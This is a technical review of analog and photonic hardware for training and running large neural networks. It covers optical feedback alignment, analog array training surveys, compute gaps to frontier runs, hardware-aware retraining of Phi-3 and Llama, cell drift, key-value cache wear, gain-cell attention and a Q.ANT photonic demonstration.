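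In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used optics to help train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters on film dialogue. They describe this scale as by far a record for unconventional training hardware. The optics performed one operation from an algorithm called direct feedback alignment.

In backpropagation the error passes back one layer at a time, so the layers have to wait for one another. Direct feedback alignment takes the error e at the network's output and sends it straight to every layer through a fixed matrix T of random numbers, so that Te replaces the Wᵀδ of backpropagation:

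δ (this layer) = (Te) × f′(y), entry by entry

Random feedback can train a network even though its updates at first point in more or less arbitrary directions. As training goes on, the forward weights move toward an arrangement in which the random feedback is useful, a process researchers call alignment. The updates don't have to follow the true gradient exactly, because a small step lowers the loss as long as it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent.

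Light is well suited to multiplying by a random matrix. In the optical unit that Wang and colleagues used, a laser shines on an array of tiny mirrors that display the error, with each entry rounded to −1, 0 or 1. The light then passes through a material that scatters it many times, and a camera records the resulting pattern. The scattering acts as a huge random matrix. The algorithm works with any random matrix that stays roughly the same, so nobody needs to know its entries. Over 20 hours, the unit's output for the same input kept a correlation of about 0.97 with its original output. In simulations of a small digit-reading network, a drop in correlation to 0.54 did no visible harm.

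This is a clever way around the precision problem, since the analog hardware gets a job in which precision hardly matters. But it is a small job. An ordinary graphics chip did the rest of the training:

- It held all the weights and ran the forward pass.
- It used the optical signal as the error at the end of each of the transformer's blocks except the last, and backpropagated within each block.
- It trained the last block and the output layer by ordinary backpropagation.
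- It formed the weight gradients and updated all the weights.

About 330 million of the parameters received the optical signal directly. The optical unit stored none of the transformer's weights. For each token position, the random projection multiplies a vector of 2,040 numbers by a 2,040 × 2,040 matrix, which takes about 8 million operations. At the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter, training takes about 6.4 billion operations per position, so the optics did roughly 0.1% of the arithmetic.

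The optical signal did contribute to learning, because the model did better than one in which the researchers trained only the last block. But its dialogue lacked logical connections. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short context of 24 tokens, which they chose to limit the number of projections. Training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for training the same model with ordinary backpropagation.

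The unit's stated top speed is 1,500 trillion operations per second at under 30 watts, but it reaches that speed only with vectors of about a million numbers. On the language task it ran at 6 billion operations per second, about 250,000 times slower. Wang and colleagues point out that each projection takes four passes through the unit and that the user can't choose the matrix, so the top speed can't be compared with a digital chip's.

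The optics look better on very wide and deep networks. With 96 fully connected layers of 3,080 neurons each, optical training took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation. In a larger test with 100 layers of 4,200 neurons, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, direct feedback alignment on a graphics chip used 21.6, and direct feedback alignment with the optical unit used 19.6. Most of the saving came from the algorithm, which needs no photonic hardware. These figures are also for a fixed number of steps, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that direct feedback alignment generally does worse than backpropagation for the same computation on graphics chips. They had more success with a climate model of 134 million parameters, which had errors close to those of the same model trained by backpropagation.

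### Electronic arrays: 205,000 weights in hardware, 123.5 million in simulation

Wu and colleagues surveyed 34 representative training results on electronic arrays. The survey covers only cases in which every weight matrix of the network is on analog arrays, so it excludes experiments that keep some layers digital.

| | Physical hardware | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 11 | 23 |
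| Smallest network | 9 weights | 79,000 weights |
| Median network | 2,800 weights | 314,000 weights |
| Largest network | 205,000 weights | 123.5 million weights |
| Largest since 2021 | 8,200 weights | 123.5 million weights |

The largest physical result dates from 2018, while the largest simulated network has grown about 140-fold since 2019, from 886,000 weights. The survey also defines physical hardware broadly, allowing cases where a computer may still process the gradients and control the pulses. Its second-largest physical entry is the 2020 phase-change memory experiment, in which software did the multiplications.

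Some papers report both physical experiments and simulations, and their larger numbers come from the simulations. *Transfer learning on edge using 14 nm CMOS-compatible ReRAM array*, presented in 2025 by Ando, Fagbohungbe and colleagues at IBM, is an example. According to the survey, the physical experiment trained a classifier with 16 weights. The vision transformer with 9.6 million weights was simulated, using about 2,500 training images. Both were transfer learning, so neither tests training from scratch. The title refers to a manufacturing process for ordinary digital chips, so the work is also relevant to whether a factory could make such arrays.

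*Open-loop analog programmable electrochemical memory array*, cited earlier for its uniform ECRAM cells, also combines a small hardware experiment with a larger simulation. The physical array trained 60 weights to classify mushrooms, while software calculated the gradients. The image network, with 13 million weights, was simulated.

Combining a small experiment with a simulation is reasonable, because the experiment measures the cells and the simulation estimates the behavior of many such cells. But 16 cells can't show how much millions of cells differ from one another, or how errors build up through dozens of layers. Simulating a larger network also won't reveal a fault that the simulation leaves out.

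The assumptions matter most in the biggest simulations. The largest before the work of Wu and colleagues was *PANTHER*, with 34 million weights. Wu and colleagues note that it depends on stable, finely graded writes that nobody has demonstrated under realistic noise. Another simulation, with 26.6 million weights, started from a digitally trained network and adapted it to only two or five of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100. It modeled errors in transferring updates between arrays as simple random noise.

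Besides the reliance on simulation, Wu and colleagues note that physical experiments commonly depend on outside equipment for control, and that none has yet established a built-in backward pass and optimizer that can scale up.

### The distance to a frontier training run

The largest network in the survey is the one Wu and colleagues simulated, with 123.6 million parameters and about 20 training tokens for each. The 6PD formula gives

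6 × (1.236 × 10⁸) × (2.47 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Some training-compute rules start at 10²⁶ operations, which is about 55 million times as much. The table gives the same comparison for other runs.

| Run | What did the training | Operations | Times smaller than 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZEN-2 on XOR | Photonic chip with a controller | At most 2.5 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Phase-change memory on digits, 2020 | Physical cells, with multiplications in software | 7 × 10¹⁰ per pass over the images | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
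| Film-dialogue transformer | Graphics chip, with one operation in optics | About 4 × 10¹⁷ | 270 million |
| Largest simulated analog transformer | Digital computer simulating arrays | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 55 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Digital chips | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 |

The figure for the film-dialogue transformer assumes two passes over the text, with each of the 1.2 million tokens appearing in 24 overlapping stretches per pass. Nearly all of that arithmetic was digital. Training in which physical analog hardware held the weights fell short of 10²⁶ operations by a factor of trillions or more, even if the 2020 experiment went over its images a hundred times.

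The gap in scale partly reflects what researchers can afford, so it doesn't prove that large-scale analog training is impossible. A digital chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second could train a model of 123.6 million parameters in about 75 minutes, but simulating analog training of the same model takes longer because the simulation must also model the converters, the noise and every pulse. Building arrays for millions of weights costs far more than simulating them, and few groups have tried.

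But some problems appear only at scale, such as the sharp drop in accuracy when Li and colleagues moved more layers onto simulated arrays. The largest simulated analog run used only about one-sixtieth of the 150 billion tokens at which Agrusa and colleagues still found the ranking of 4-bit digital recipes unsettled. Holding the 552 billion weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would require about 2.7 million copies of the largest physical system in the survey, and training them would mean keeping all those copies working together for hundreds of thousands of updates.

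## Moving a digitally trained model onto an analog chip

A model doesn't have to learn on the chip that runs it. A developer can train it on digital hardware and then copy the finished weights into an analog chip's memory cells. A direct copy usually loses accuracy, because the cells store the weights with errors and the converters round and clip the signals. The usual remedy is hardware-aware training, which is digital training that simulates the target chip's noise and limits so that the finished model tolerates them. The full procedure has four steps:

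1. Retrain the finished model briefly on digital chips, with simulated noise, clipped weights and fixed input ranges.
2. Program the cells, checking and correcting each one until it is close to its target.
3. Calibrate the converters of the individual chip.
4. Correct for drift in the cells while the model is in use, and reprogram them when the correction no longer suffices.

Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated this on 11 networks with 0.4 to 108 million parameters. One of them, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into a thousand classes and misclassifies 23.9% of them when run digitally. An hour after being copied directly into simulated phase-change memory (PCM), it misclassified 36.5%. With retraining, the error rate after an hour was 24.8%. Five of the 11 retrained networks had lost less than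 1% of their advantage over random guessing after an hour, and none had lost more than 3%. Recurrent networks, which process speech and text step by step, tolerated the analog errors best, and image networks generally did worst.

### Retraining with simulated errors

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) extended the method to billion-parameter language models, using Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

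The researchers didn't have the original training data, so they had each model generate its own, 20 billion tokens in all. They then trained a copy of each model to match the original's probabilities for each next token, a technique called distillation. In a smaller test on a billion tokens of web text, ordinary next-token training scored 8 points lower on average than distillation, because it pulls the model toward the new text and away from its original training. More data helped up to 20 billion tokens, but at 40 billion the Llama model's average score was slightly lower.

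During retraining, the computer simulates several of the chip's limits, including the fixed input range of its digital-to-analog converters. Rescaling the inputs for every token takes extra circuitry, so many analog designs set the range once per layer. A range that is too narrow clips large inputs, while one that is too wide rounds most inputs to a few coarse steps. Because early clipping hindered learning, Büchel and colleagues started with very wide ranges and let training narrow them.

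Fixing the ranges only after training lowered the accuracy of two models compressed with SpinQuant, a method that reduces a finished model to 4-bit weights without retraining the whole model. The Phi model averaged 67.6% on nine benchmarks when the system recomputed the ranges for every token, and 63.3% with fixed ranges. The Llama model fell from 42.4% to 25.3%, and with fixed ranges it did no better than guessing on the knowledge test MMLU. The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) also have fixed ranges, but retraining with them lowered scores by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

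The computer also adds random noise to every weight in each forward pass:

noisy weight = weight + γ × (largest weight feeding the same output) × (random number)

Here γ is 0.02 for Phi and 0.03 for Llama, and the random number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise is new each time, so the model can't adapt to one particular pattern of errors. Training with 4-bit rounding gives less protection because the rounding errors are predictable. But too much noise makes the model worse even on perfect hardware.

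After every optimizer step, the computer clips weights more than about three standard deviations from zero. This helps because the chip assigns its highest conductance to the largest weight, so that weight sets the range the cells must cover. Suppose a typical weight is 0.02, the largest is 0.20, and cells err by 2% of the full range. The error is then 0.004, or 20% of a typical weight. If clipping reduces the largest weight to 0.06, the error falls to 0.0012, or 6% of a typical weight. In a test on Phi, clipping raised the average score under noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5.

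Retraining does not usually simulate drift. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* leaves drift out because its dependence on time is hard to build into the loss.

### Programming and calibrating the chip

The controller then loads the model by write-and-verify, pulsing and rereading each cell as described earlier for resistive memory. A gap remains between each cell's conductance and its target, which engineers call programming noise. This noise was the largest source of error on the 64-core IBM chip whose measurements Büchel and colleagues used. Using two devices for each weight reduces the noise by about 30%, because their errors partly cancel.

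Programming noise stays in the cells until they are reprogrammed, so a chip computes every answer with the same slightly wrong weights. Another chip loaded with the same model will have different errors. Over ten simulated programmings, the original Phi model averaged 58.5% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, with a spread of ±8.1 points, while the retrained model averaged 71.4%, with a spread of ±1.0. At twice the measured noise, the original model's average over nine benchmarks fell to 33.6%, compared with 58.1% for the retrained model.

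Some cells can't be programmed at all. In simulations by Rasch and colleagues, even the most sensitive network tolerated 0.42% of cells stuck at zero, but 0.05% stuck at the highest conductance noticeably harmed some large image networks.

Calibration deals with errors that repeat. Each ADC has a slightly different response, so engineers measure its outputs and calculate a correction:

corrected output = scale × reading + offset

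Calibration can correct a column that always reads 4% high by dividing its output by 1.04. It can't remove random noise, and retraining for a general type of noise doesn't correct the faults of a particular chip, so a deployment needs both. Errors at the input and output converters need special care. When Rasch and colleagues increased one kind of error at a time until the multiplication results were equally inaccurate, noise and distortion at the inputs and outputs harmed the networks more than errors in the weights did.

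### Correcting for drift

The conductance of PCM cells falls after programming, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. According to Rasch and colleagues, cells lose a similar proportion between one second and one hour as between one hour and one year. A power law produces this pattern. If conductance falls as t^−0.05, where t is the time since programming, it drops by about a third over the first of those periods and by roughly a third of what remains over the second.

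Chips can partly correct for drift by digitally multiplying all the outputs by one number, such as 1.5 after a loss of one third. The correction is incomplete because some cells drift faster than others, and it amplifies other noise along with the signal. Büchel and colleagues simulated the effect on the retrained Phi model's answers to medical exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 45.9% after a minute to 42.1% after a day and 33.7% after a year, compared with about 22% for guessing.

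Reprogramming the cells resets the drift, but the operator has to keep a digital copy of the weights. A weekly refresh for five years takes 260 writes per cell, compared with about a million for the training run considered earlier, so wear is not a concern here.

### How well the retrained language models work

The table shows average scores in percent on the nine benchmarks. The 4-bit digital models use 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The LLM-QAT method retrains a model to tolerate rounding.

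| Version | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Original, with simulated chip noise | 62.0 | 35.7 |
| Retrained for analog, without noise | 68.4 | 43.2 |
| Retrained for analog, with simulated chip noise | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit digital | 65.7 | 40.2 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit digital, fixed input ranges | 63.3 | 25.3 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit digital, ranges set for each token | 67.6 | 42.4 |

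With simulated noise, the retrained models match ordinary 4-bit models but score 4 to 5 points below the 16-bit originals. The gap is wider on harder tasks. On GSM8K, Phi's score fell from 79.9% to 71.4% after retraining and noise, and Llama's fell from 45.8% to 30.8%.

Noise can also weaken a model's safety training. The original Phi refused 82% of harmful requests without noise and 73% with simulated chip noise, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The retrained model refused 81% with noise.

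Extra computation at answer time can recover some of the lost accuracy. Büchel and colleagues had each model answer the competition problems in MATH-500 up to 256 times and used a separate model to score the answers and help choose one. The noisy retrained Phi's accuracy rose from 27.5% with one answer to 49.5% with 256, slightly ahead of the 4-bit LLM-QAT model's 47.7%. The original Phi rose from 35.2% to 56.8%, so its lead hardly changed. For Llama, the retrained model's gap with the original narrowed from 11.1 to 7.5 points.

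The noisy Phi needed four answers per question, scoring 38.3%, to beat the original model's single answer. Büchel and colleagues estimate that a simulated analog system would be 3.6 times as energy-efficient as an idealized graphics chip that is never idle. Generating four answers would cancel that advantage, although real graphics chips are less efficient than the idealized one. Büchel and colleagues still think analog hardware suits the trend toward more computation at answer time, but they call it "rather unsuitable for training".

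All of these benchmark results come from simulation. The noise model is based on measurements from a physical chip, but neither language model ran on one. The main results account only for programming noise and for rounding and clipping in the converters. Drift and read noise were tested separately on two benchmarks.

### What physical chips have run

The models researchers have run on physical chips are much smaller. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues ran a speech recognition network with 45 million weights on several PCM chips. It came within about one percentage point of the digital result without hardware-aware training, which fits the finding that recurrent networks are tolerant. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025), Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues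 put a small transformer on one chip. Its 7.1 million weights used 28.3 million devices, and its accuracy on seven language tasks averaged 1.8% below the digital version.

IBM and the memory maker Micron have since built a much denser chip by bonding a logic chip to flash memory with many layers of cells (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM*). The researchers programmed it with an image-classification network of 11 million weights, using 16 conductance levels. The chip did the matrix multiplications and software did the rest. Accuracy was 95.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.39% in software, and 76.57% on the harder CIFAR-100, compared with 79.8%.

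This chip's density matters more than the size of its network. It holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, about 70 times as many as the 2023 speech chip. That makes large analog models plausible, since all of Phi-3-mini would fit on about 800 square millimeters, roughly the area of one very large processor. But the controller has to erase a whole block of flash cells before setting them one by one. That is acceptable for loading a model, but it makes the memory a poor candidate for training, which would change every weight after each batch.

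### Larger models without retraining

Büchel and colleagues call hardware-aware training essential for accurate results, but newer simulations suggest that some models don't need it. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. They rearranged the calculation so that the chip's errors affect the output less, without changing the result that perfect hardware would give.

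They first subtract each input's average value and add the average's fixed contribution back digitally. They then mix groups of weights so that no single value is much larger than the others. For example, mixing four outputs of 8, 0, 0 and 0 can produce four values that are each 4 or −4. The sum of the squares stays at 64, but the ADC needs only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards. The extra work adds less than 1% to the model's operations.

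On simulated resistive memory with 6-bit ADCs, the method raised the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4's score from 27.0% to 72.2%, close to the 74.4% it scored digitally. In a reproduction of the Büchel test on fewer benchmarks, Phi-3-mini scored 78.4% with the method and 79.7% when retrained, while Llama-3.2-1B scored 42.8% with the method and 45.5% when retrained. Larger models generally did better, which is encouraging for analog chips, but Phi-4 has less than a hundredth of the 1.6 trillion parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

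### What the adaptation costs

Even with full retraining, adaptation takes little computation compared with the original pretraining. For a model with P parameters and D tokens of retraining data, each part of the work costs roughly:

- generating the data: 2PD operations
- running the original model to get its probabilities: 2PD for each pass over the data
- training the copy: 6PD for each pass

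Büchel and colleagues list two passes in their training settings, which gives a total of 2PD + 4PD + 12PD = 18PD. Pretraining costs 6P times the number of pretraining tokens, so

adaptation ÷ pretraining = 3 × (retraining tokens ÷ pretraining tokens)

"Analog Foundation Models" puts its 20 billion training tokens at less than 1% of the pretraining total. The adaptation therefore takes less than 3% of the original computation, or less than 1.5% if the 20 billion already counts both passes over the data. For Phi-3-mini, the adaptation takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations (18 × 3.8 billion parameters × 20 billion tokens), roughly 1/70,000 of the 10²⁶ at which some training-compute rules begin.

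The Phi run took 230 hours on 96 V100 graphics chips, which date from 2017. Based on the researchers' comparison of the V100 with the newer A100, one server with eight A100s would need about 19 days. Simulating noise and rounding makes the main calculations about three times slower, so the run accounts for a larger share of machine time than of operations.

A frontier model would need more hardware. If 20 billion tokens were enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, adaptation would take about 1.8 × 10²² operations, or 0.2% of its pretraining. A cluster of 256 digital chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, could finish in two days, or six days with the threefold slowdown. Memory would limit how small the cluster could be, because the master weights, gradients and optimizer averages would fill about 26 terabytes. *Robust Parameter-Efficient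 LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this memory use by training only small added matrices. Nobody has tested whether 20 billion tokens would be enough for a model of this size.

Deploying a model this way requires its weights, a modest digital cluster and the analog chips, but not frontier-scale training or the original training data. The weights have to be programmed into the chip's cells, so access through a company's online service is not enough. Most deployers may not need the cluster, because hardware-aware training prepares a model for a type of chip rather than an individual chip. One group can retrain an open model and publish the result for others to program onto their own chips and calibrate.

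The same retraining also helps models run on digital chips. When Büchel and colleagues rounded their retrained Phi model to 4 bits for an ordinary digital chip, it averaged 66.6%, ahead of LLM-QAT at 65.6% and about a point behind the best version of SpinQuant. The rounded Llama model averaged 41.9%, also ahead of LLM-QAT. Clipping the weights reduces rounding errors for the same reason that it reduces cell errors. Developers already retrain models to run on cheaper digital chips, so an observer cannot tell from a retraining run of this size which kind of hardware the model is meant for.

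## Running transformers: attention and the key-value cache

The weights programmed into an analog chip stay the same from one query to the next. Attention, which mixes information between tokens, instead multiplies by numbers that the model computes from the text as it runs. A chip that holds all of a transformer's weights in its cells still needs a way to store those numbers and multiply by them.

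### Two products without a fixed weight

In each attention layer, three weight matrices turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information a token offers, and the value holds the information itself. The layer then computes two products:

scores = qKᵀ

output = softmax(scores / √d) × V

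Here q is the new token's query, K and V hold a key and a value for each token so far, and d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three earlier tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first entries of their values are 10, 0 and 5, the first entry of the output is about 7.1.

The three weight matrices stay fixed while the model runs, so they suit a crossbar array. The review *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* notes that the two products raise new problems for such arrays, because queries, keys, attention weights and values all depend on the text.

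A language model generates one token at a time, and computing attention for each new token requires the keys and values of all the earlier ones. To avoid recomputing them, the system stores them in the key-value cache. It can discard the queries, as *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains, because no later token uses them. A weight-stationary array can compute attention by storing the keys and values in its cells and taking the query as input. But the chip then has to write to new cells for every token and, once the array is full, overwrite the oldest ones.

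### How often a cache cell changes

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. One token therefore adds

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 values

A buffer for 8,192 tokens holds about 537 million values. At 1,000 tokens a second, the model fills it in 8.2 seconds and then starts overwriting it from the beginning. Keeping the cache in the array therefore means writing each cell about 3.8 million times a year. That is more than in the entire ten-trillion-token training run considered earlier, in which a hybrid system wrote each cell about a million times.

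The rate doesn't depend on the size of the model:

rewrites per year = tokens per second × 31.5 million / tokens in the buffer

This model can run much faster than a thousand tokens a second. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a digital chip from the startup Taalas, with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B hard-wired into it, produces about 10,000 tokens a second for each user. At that speed a cache cell would change 38 million times a year. The user's prompt adds more writes, because its tokens also need cache entries. If every conversation starts at the same end of the buffer, short conversations will wear out the first cells long before the last, unless the controller moves the starting point.

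The cells' lifetime would depend on the type of non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Flash cells survive 10⁴ to 10⁵ writes, according to *Using Cache-coloring to Mitigate Inter-set Write Variation in Non-volatile Caches* (2013), so at 1,000 tokens a second they would wear out in one to ten days. Estimates for phase-change memory (PCM) range from 10⁶ writes in *Improving the Performance and Endurance of Persistent Memory with Loose-Ordering Consistency* (2017) to 10⁹ in *Storage Class Memory* (2019), which would give a lifetime of three months to 260 years. The published range for resistive memory is even wider. The IBM resistive array described earlier averaged 11 pulses per write. At that rate, if every pulse causes as much wear as a full write, a cell rated for 10⁸ writes would last a little over two years.

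Write time is a tighter limit. At 1,000 tokens a second, the chip has one millisecond to store each token's 65,536 values. *Storage Class Memory* puts a PCM write at 500 nanoseconds, so writing the values one after another would take 33 milliseconds. If each head has its own pair of arrays and all the arrays write at once, each array stores only 128 values, which takes 64 microseconds at one pulse per value. At 11 pulses per value, it takes 0.7 milliseconds, before counting the reads that check each pulse. That just about fits the time available at 1,000 tokens a second, but it is too slow for 10,000.

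Researchers disagree about whether non-volatile cells are practical for storing the key-value cache. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) rules them out as too slow, too energy-intensive and too quick to wear out. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats rewriting them as physically feasible with reasonable energy use. On wear and speed, the Llama figures are compatible with both views. Good resistive or phase-change cells could keep up with one user at moderate speed, but weaker cells or a faster chip would fail.

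Capacity is also a problem. According to Wright and colleagues, the largest programmable crossbar chips hold fewer than 100 million parameters, so the cache for a single 8,192-token conversation would fill more than five of them. The much denser flash chip from IBM and Micron could hold the cache, but its cells would wear out within days.

### Noise in the stored keys and values

Cells that survive the writes still store each value with some error. Feng and colleagues simulated nine language models with their keys and values stored in analog arrays, using a noise model fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips. The models' average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91. A perplexity of 11 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. Much of the increase came from the two smallest models, which have about a billion parameters or fewer.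 The average for the other seven still rose substantially, from 10.2 to 17.6.

The damage comes mostly from errors in a few tokens. Attention weights must add up to 1, so even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, usually to the first token. An error in that token's key therefore disturbs every later step. The most recent tokens also matter a great deal because they carry the immediate context.

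Feng and colleagues propose keeping the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory and the rest in the analog arrays. This lowered average perplexity to 11.95 and used an estimated 3% more energy and 4% more time than an unprotected analog cache. Tokens that drop out of the recent group stay in digital memory until there are enough to write as a batch. In another version, the analog arrays process only the prompt, and digital circuits generate the answer from a complete digital copy of the cache. That lowered perplexity further, to 11.51.

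The gap between the versions widens as noise increases. At a noise level meant to represent a chip at 100°C, Qwen3-8B solved 42.7% of the GSM8K math problems with an unprotected analog cache, 80.2% with the protected one and 84.8% when it generated its answers digitally. For very long texts, the design keeps most of the cache in conventional memory outside the chip. At 512,000 tokens, this off-chip portion takes up about 32 gigabytes.

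### Leaving attention to digital circuits

Many designers avoid these problems by leaving attention and its cache digital. Spoon, Tsai and colleagues (2021) did so in *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, a study of running the language model BERT on phase-change memory. In their design, analog arrays multiply by the fixed weights, and digital circuits compute attention using as few as 6 bits per number. Wu and colleagues divided the work the same way in their training simulations.

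Digital attention is accurate, but it brings back the data movement that in-memory computing is supposed to avoid. The digital circuits have to read the whole cache for each new token. At 16 bits per value, the 8,192-token Llama cache takes up 1.07 gigabytes, so generating 1,000 tokens a second requires reading more than a terabyte per second.

Developers have reduced this load by changing the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) reports that the cache of the larger Llama-3-70B takes about 42 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, compared with 336 without sharing. DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values together and needs 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 for either Llama model.

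### Gain cells: quick to write, quick to forget

Leroux and colleagues chose the gain cell for the cache, which stores a value as charge on a capacitor. A separate transistor reads the voltage without draining the charge, which lets many cells take part in a multiplication at once. Writing a value takes 10 nanoseconds, and the cells can be rewritten many times because writing only moves charge.

Their design also avoids converting the scores between the two products. There is one score for every cached token in every query head, which comes to 8.4 million scores per new token for Llama 3.1 8B with a full 8,192-token buffer. Ulmann and colleagues warn that digitizing them all can cancel the savings from analog computing. Softmax is another obstacle, because it has to add up a result from every token before it can finish any of them. The design deals with both as follows:

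1. The chip writes the new token's key into one column of the first array, as one of 8 voltage levels per cell.
2. The query enters as pulses of up to 15 nanoseconds, with longer pulses for larger numbers. Each cell passes a current that depends on its stored voltage, and the total charge from a column is that token's score. Meanwhile, the chip writes the new value into the second array.
3. A circuit turns each score into a new pulse. Negative scores produce no pulse, and positive ones produce a longer pulse as they rise, up to a maximum. This simple function, called HardSigmoid, replaces softmax and treats each token separately.
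4. The pulses go straight into the second array, which multiplies them by the stored values.
5. Digital counters measure the results, and digital adders combine those from different arrays.

Each array has 64 rows and 64 columns, and 16 pairs of arrays hold the latest 1,024 tokens for one attention head. The model can't attend directly to older tokens.

The weakness of gain cells is that their stored charge leaks away. In the simulated silicon version, the charge decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so about 37% remains after that time. The researchers tested a 12-layer model and assumed 65 nanoseconds per layer, so the oldest of the 1,024 tokens is 0.8 milliseconds old and its stored value has fallen by about 15%. That loss is tolerable, and some models deliberately give older tokens less weight.

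But the assumed time covers only attention. In the Llama example, a value has to last 8.2 seconds, far longer than the silicon cell can hold it without refreshing. Leroux and colleagues point to cells made with oxide semiconductors, whose time constants are about a thousand times longer. Even with a time constant of 5 seconds, a value would fall to about a fifth of its original size after 8.2 seconds.

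A trained model can't run on this hardware unchanged, because HardSigmoid, the short window and the coarse levels all alter the calculation. Leroux and colleagues adapted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by rescaling each layer and then training it further on a digital computer. The adapted 124-million-parameter model averaged 41.8% on a set of language tasks, compared with 43.0% for the public model and 41.5% for a software model trained from scratch for the same number of steps. With 1.5 billion parameters, the adapted model scored 51.7%, the public model 55.1% and the model trained from scratch 50.2%.

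Adapting the smaller model required training on about 26 billion tokens in total, based on its batch size and step count. That is more than the 20 billion that Büchel and colleagues used to prepare Phi-3-mini, a model 30 times larger, for analog weights.

For one attention head, the simulated design takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules per token. Using measurements on graphics chips as a baseline, Leroux and colleagues calculate that it computes attention 100 times faster than an NVIDIA H100 and uses 70,000 times less energy. These ratios overstate the likely gain in a data center because the H100 was generating one token at a time for a very small model, which leaves most of the chip idle. The comparison also excludes the rest of the transformer. Even in the analog design, digital control and routing use about two-thirds of the energy.

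The complete system, which nobody has yet built, would also take up a lot of space at the scale of Llama 3.1 8B. Leroux and colleagues estimate half a square millimeter for one head with 1,024 tokens. Scaling that up to 256 key-value heads, vectors twice as long and 8,192 tokens gives about 2,000 square millimeters for a single conversation, the area of about two and a half very large processors. Smaller cells stacked in layers could reduce this considerably.

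### Reloading both operands in light

Photonic designers have another option, which is to store neither operand on the chip. In a homodyne multiplier, one modulator sets the amplitude a of a light beam and another sets the amplitude b of a second beam. The beams meet in a splitter whose two outputs carry their sum and their difference. Detectors measure power, which is the square of amplitude, and subtracting one reading from the other leaves the product:

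(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

If a is 3 and b is 2, the readings are 25 and 1, and the difference is 24, which is four times the product of a and b. Sending in one pair after another and letting the charge build up gives a dot product. Both operands can change billions of times a second, and there are no memory cells to wear out. Only the inputs change that fast in chips such as ZEN-2, which ran a small language model by loading its weights tile by tile.

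The drawback of a photonic chip is that it has to fetch every number from digital memory and pass it through a converter each time it uses it. The conversion is worthwhile when each converted number is used in many multiplications. While the model reads a long prompt, the chip can split the light that carries a key and multiply it by the queries of many tokens at once. While the model writes an answer, each conversation has only one new token at a time, and in Llama 3.1 8B each key is multiplied by only four queries. The photonic chip then has to wait for the same gigabyte of cache as a digital chip.

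### Q.ANT's language-model demonstration

The German company Q.ANT replaced attention with an operation that is easy to perform with light. On November 17, 2026, at a supercomputing conference in Chicago, it showed a language model running on its photonic processor, the NPU Gen 2+, together with an AMD graphics chip. This account of what the system did comes from Q.ANT's own press release, which Photonics Online carried as *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*.

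According to the company, the photonic chip computed discrete Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer. A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, so every output mixes all the inputs. Like attention, it passes information between tokens, but the mixing pattern is always the same. Because it has no queries or keys, an optical component with a fixed shape can do the whole operation in one pass. The system still has to store information about earlier tokens to feed into the transform.

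The release describes the photonic chip as a co-processor for selected operations, so conventional hardware runs the rest of the model. Q.ANT's account of the demonstration doesn't name the model or report its accuracy, speed or energy use. Without those figures, readers can't tell how much worse the model performed without attention or how much of the computation the photonic chip did. The demonstration also doesn't show that a photonic chip can run an existing model like Llama, which depends on attention that adapts to the text. A developer would have to train or retrain a model with Fourier layers, presumably on digital chips.

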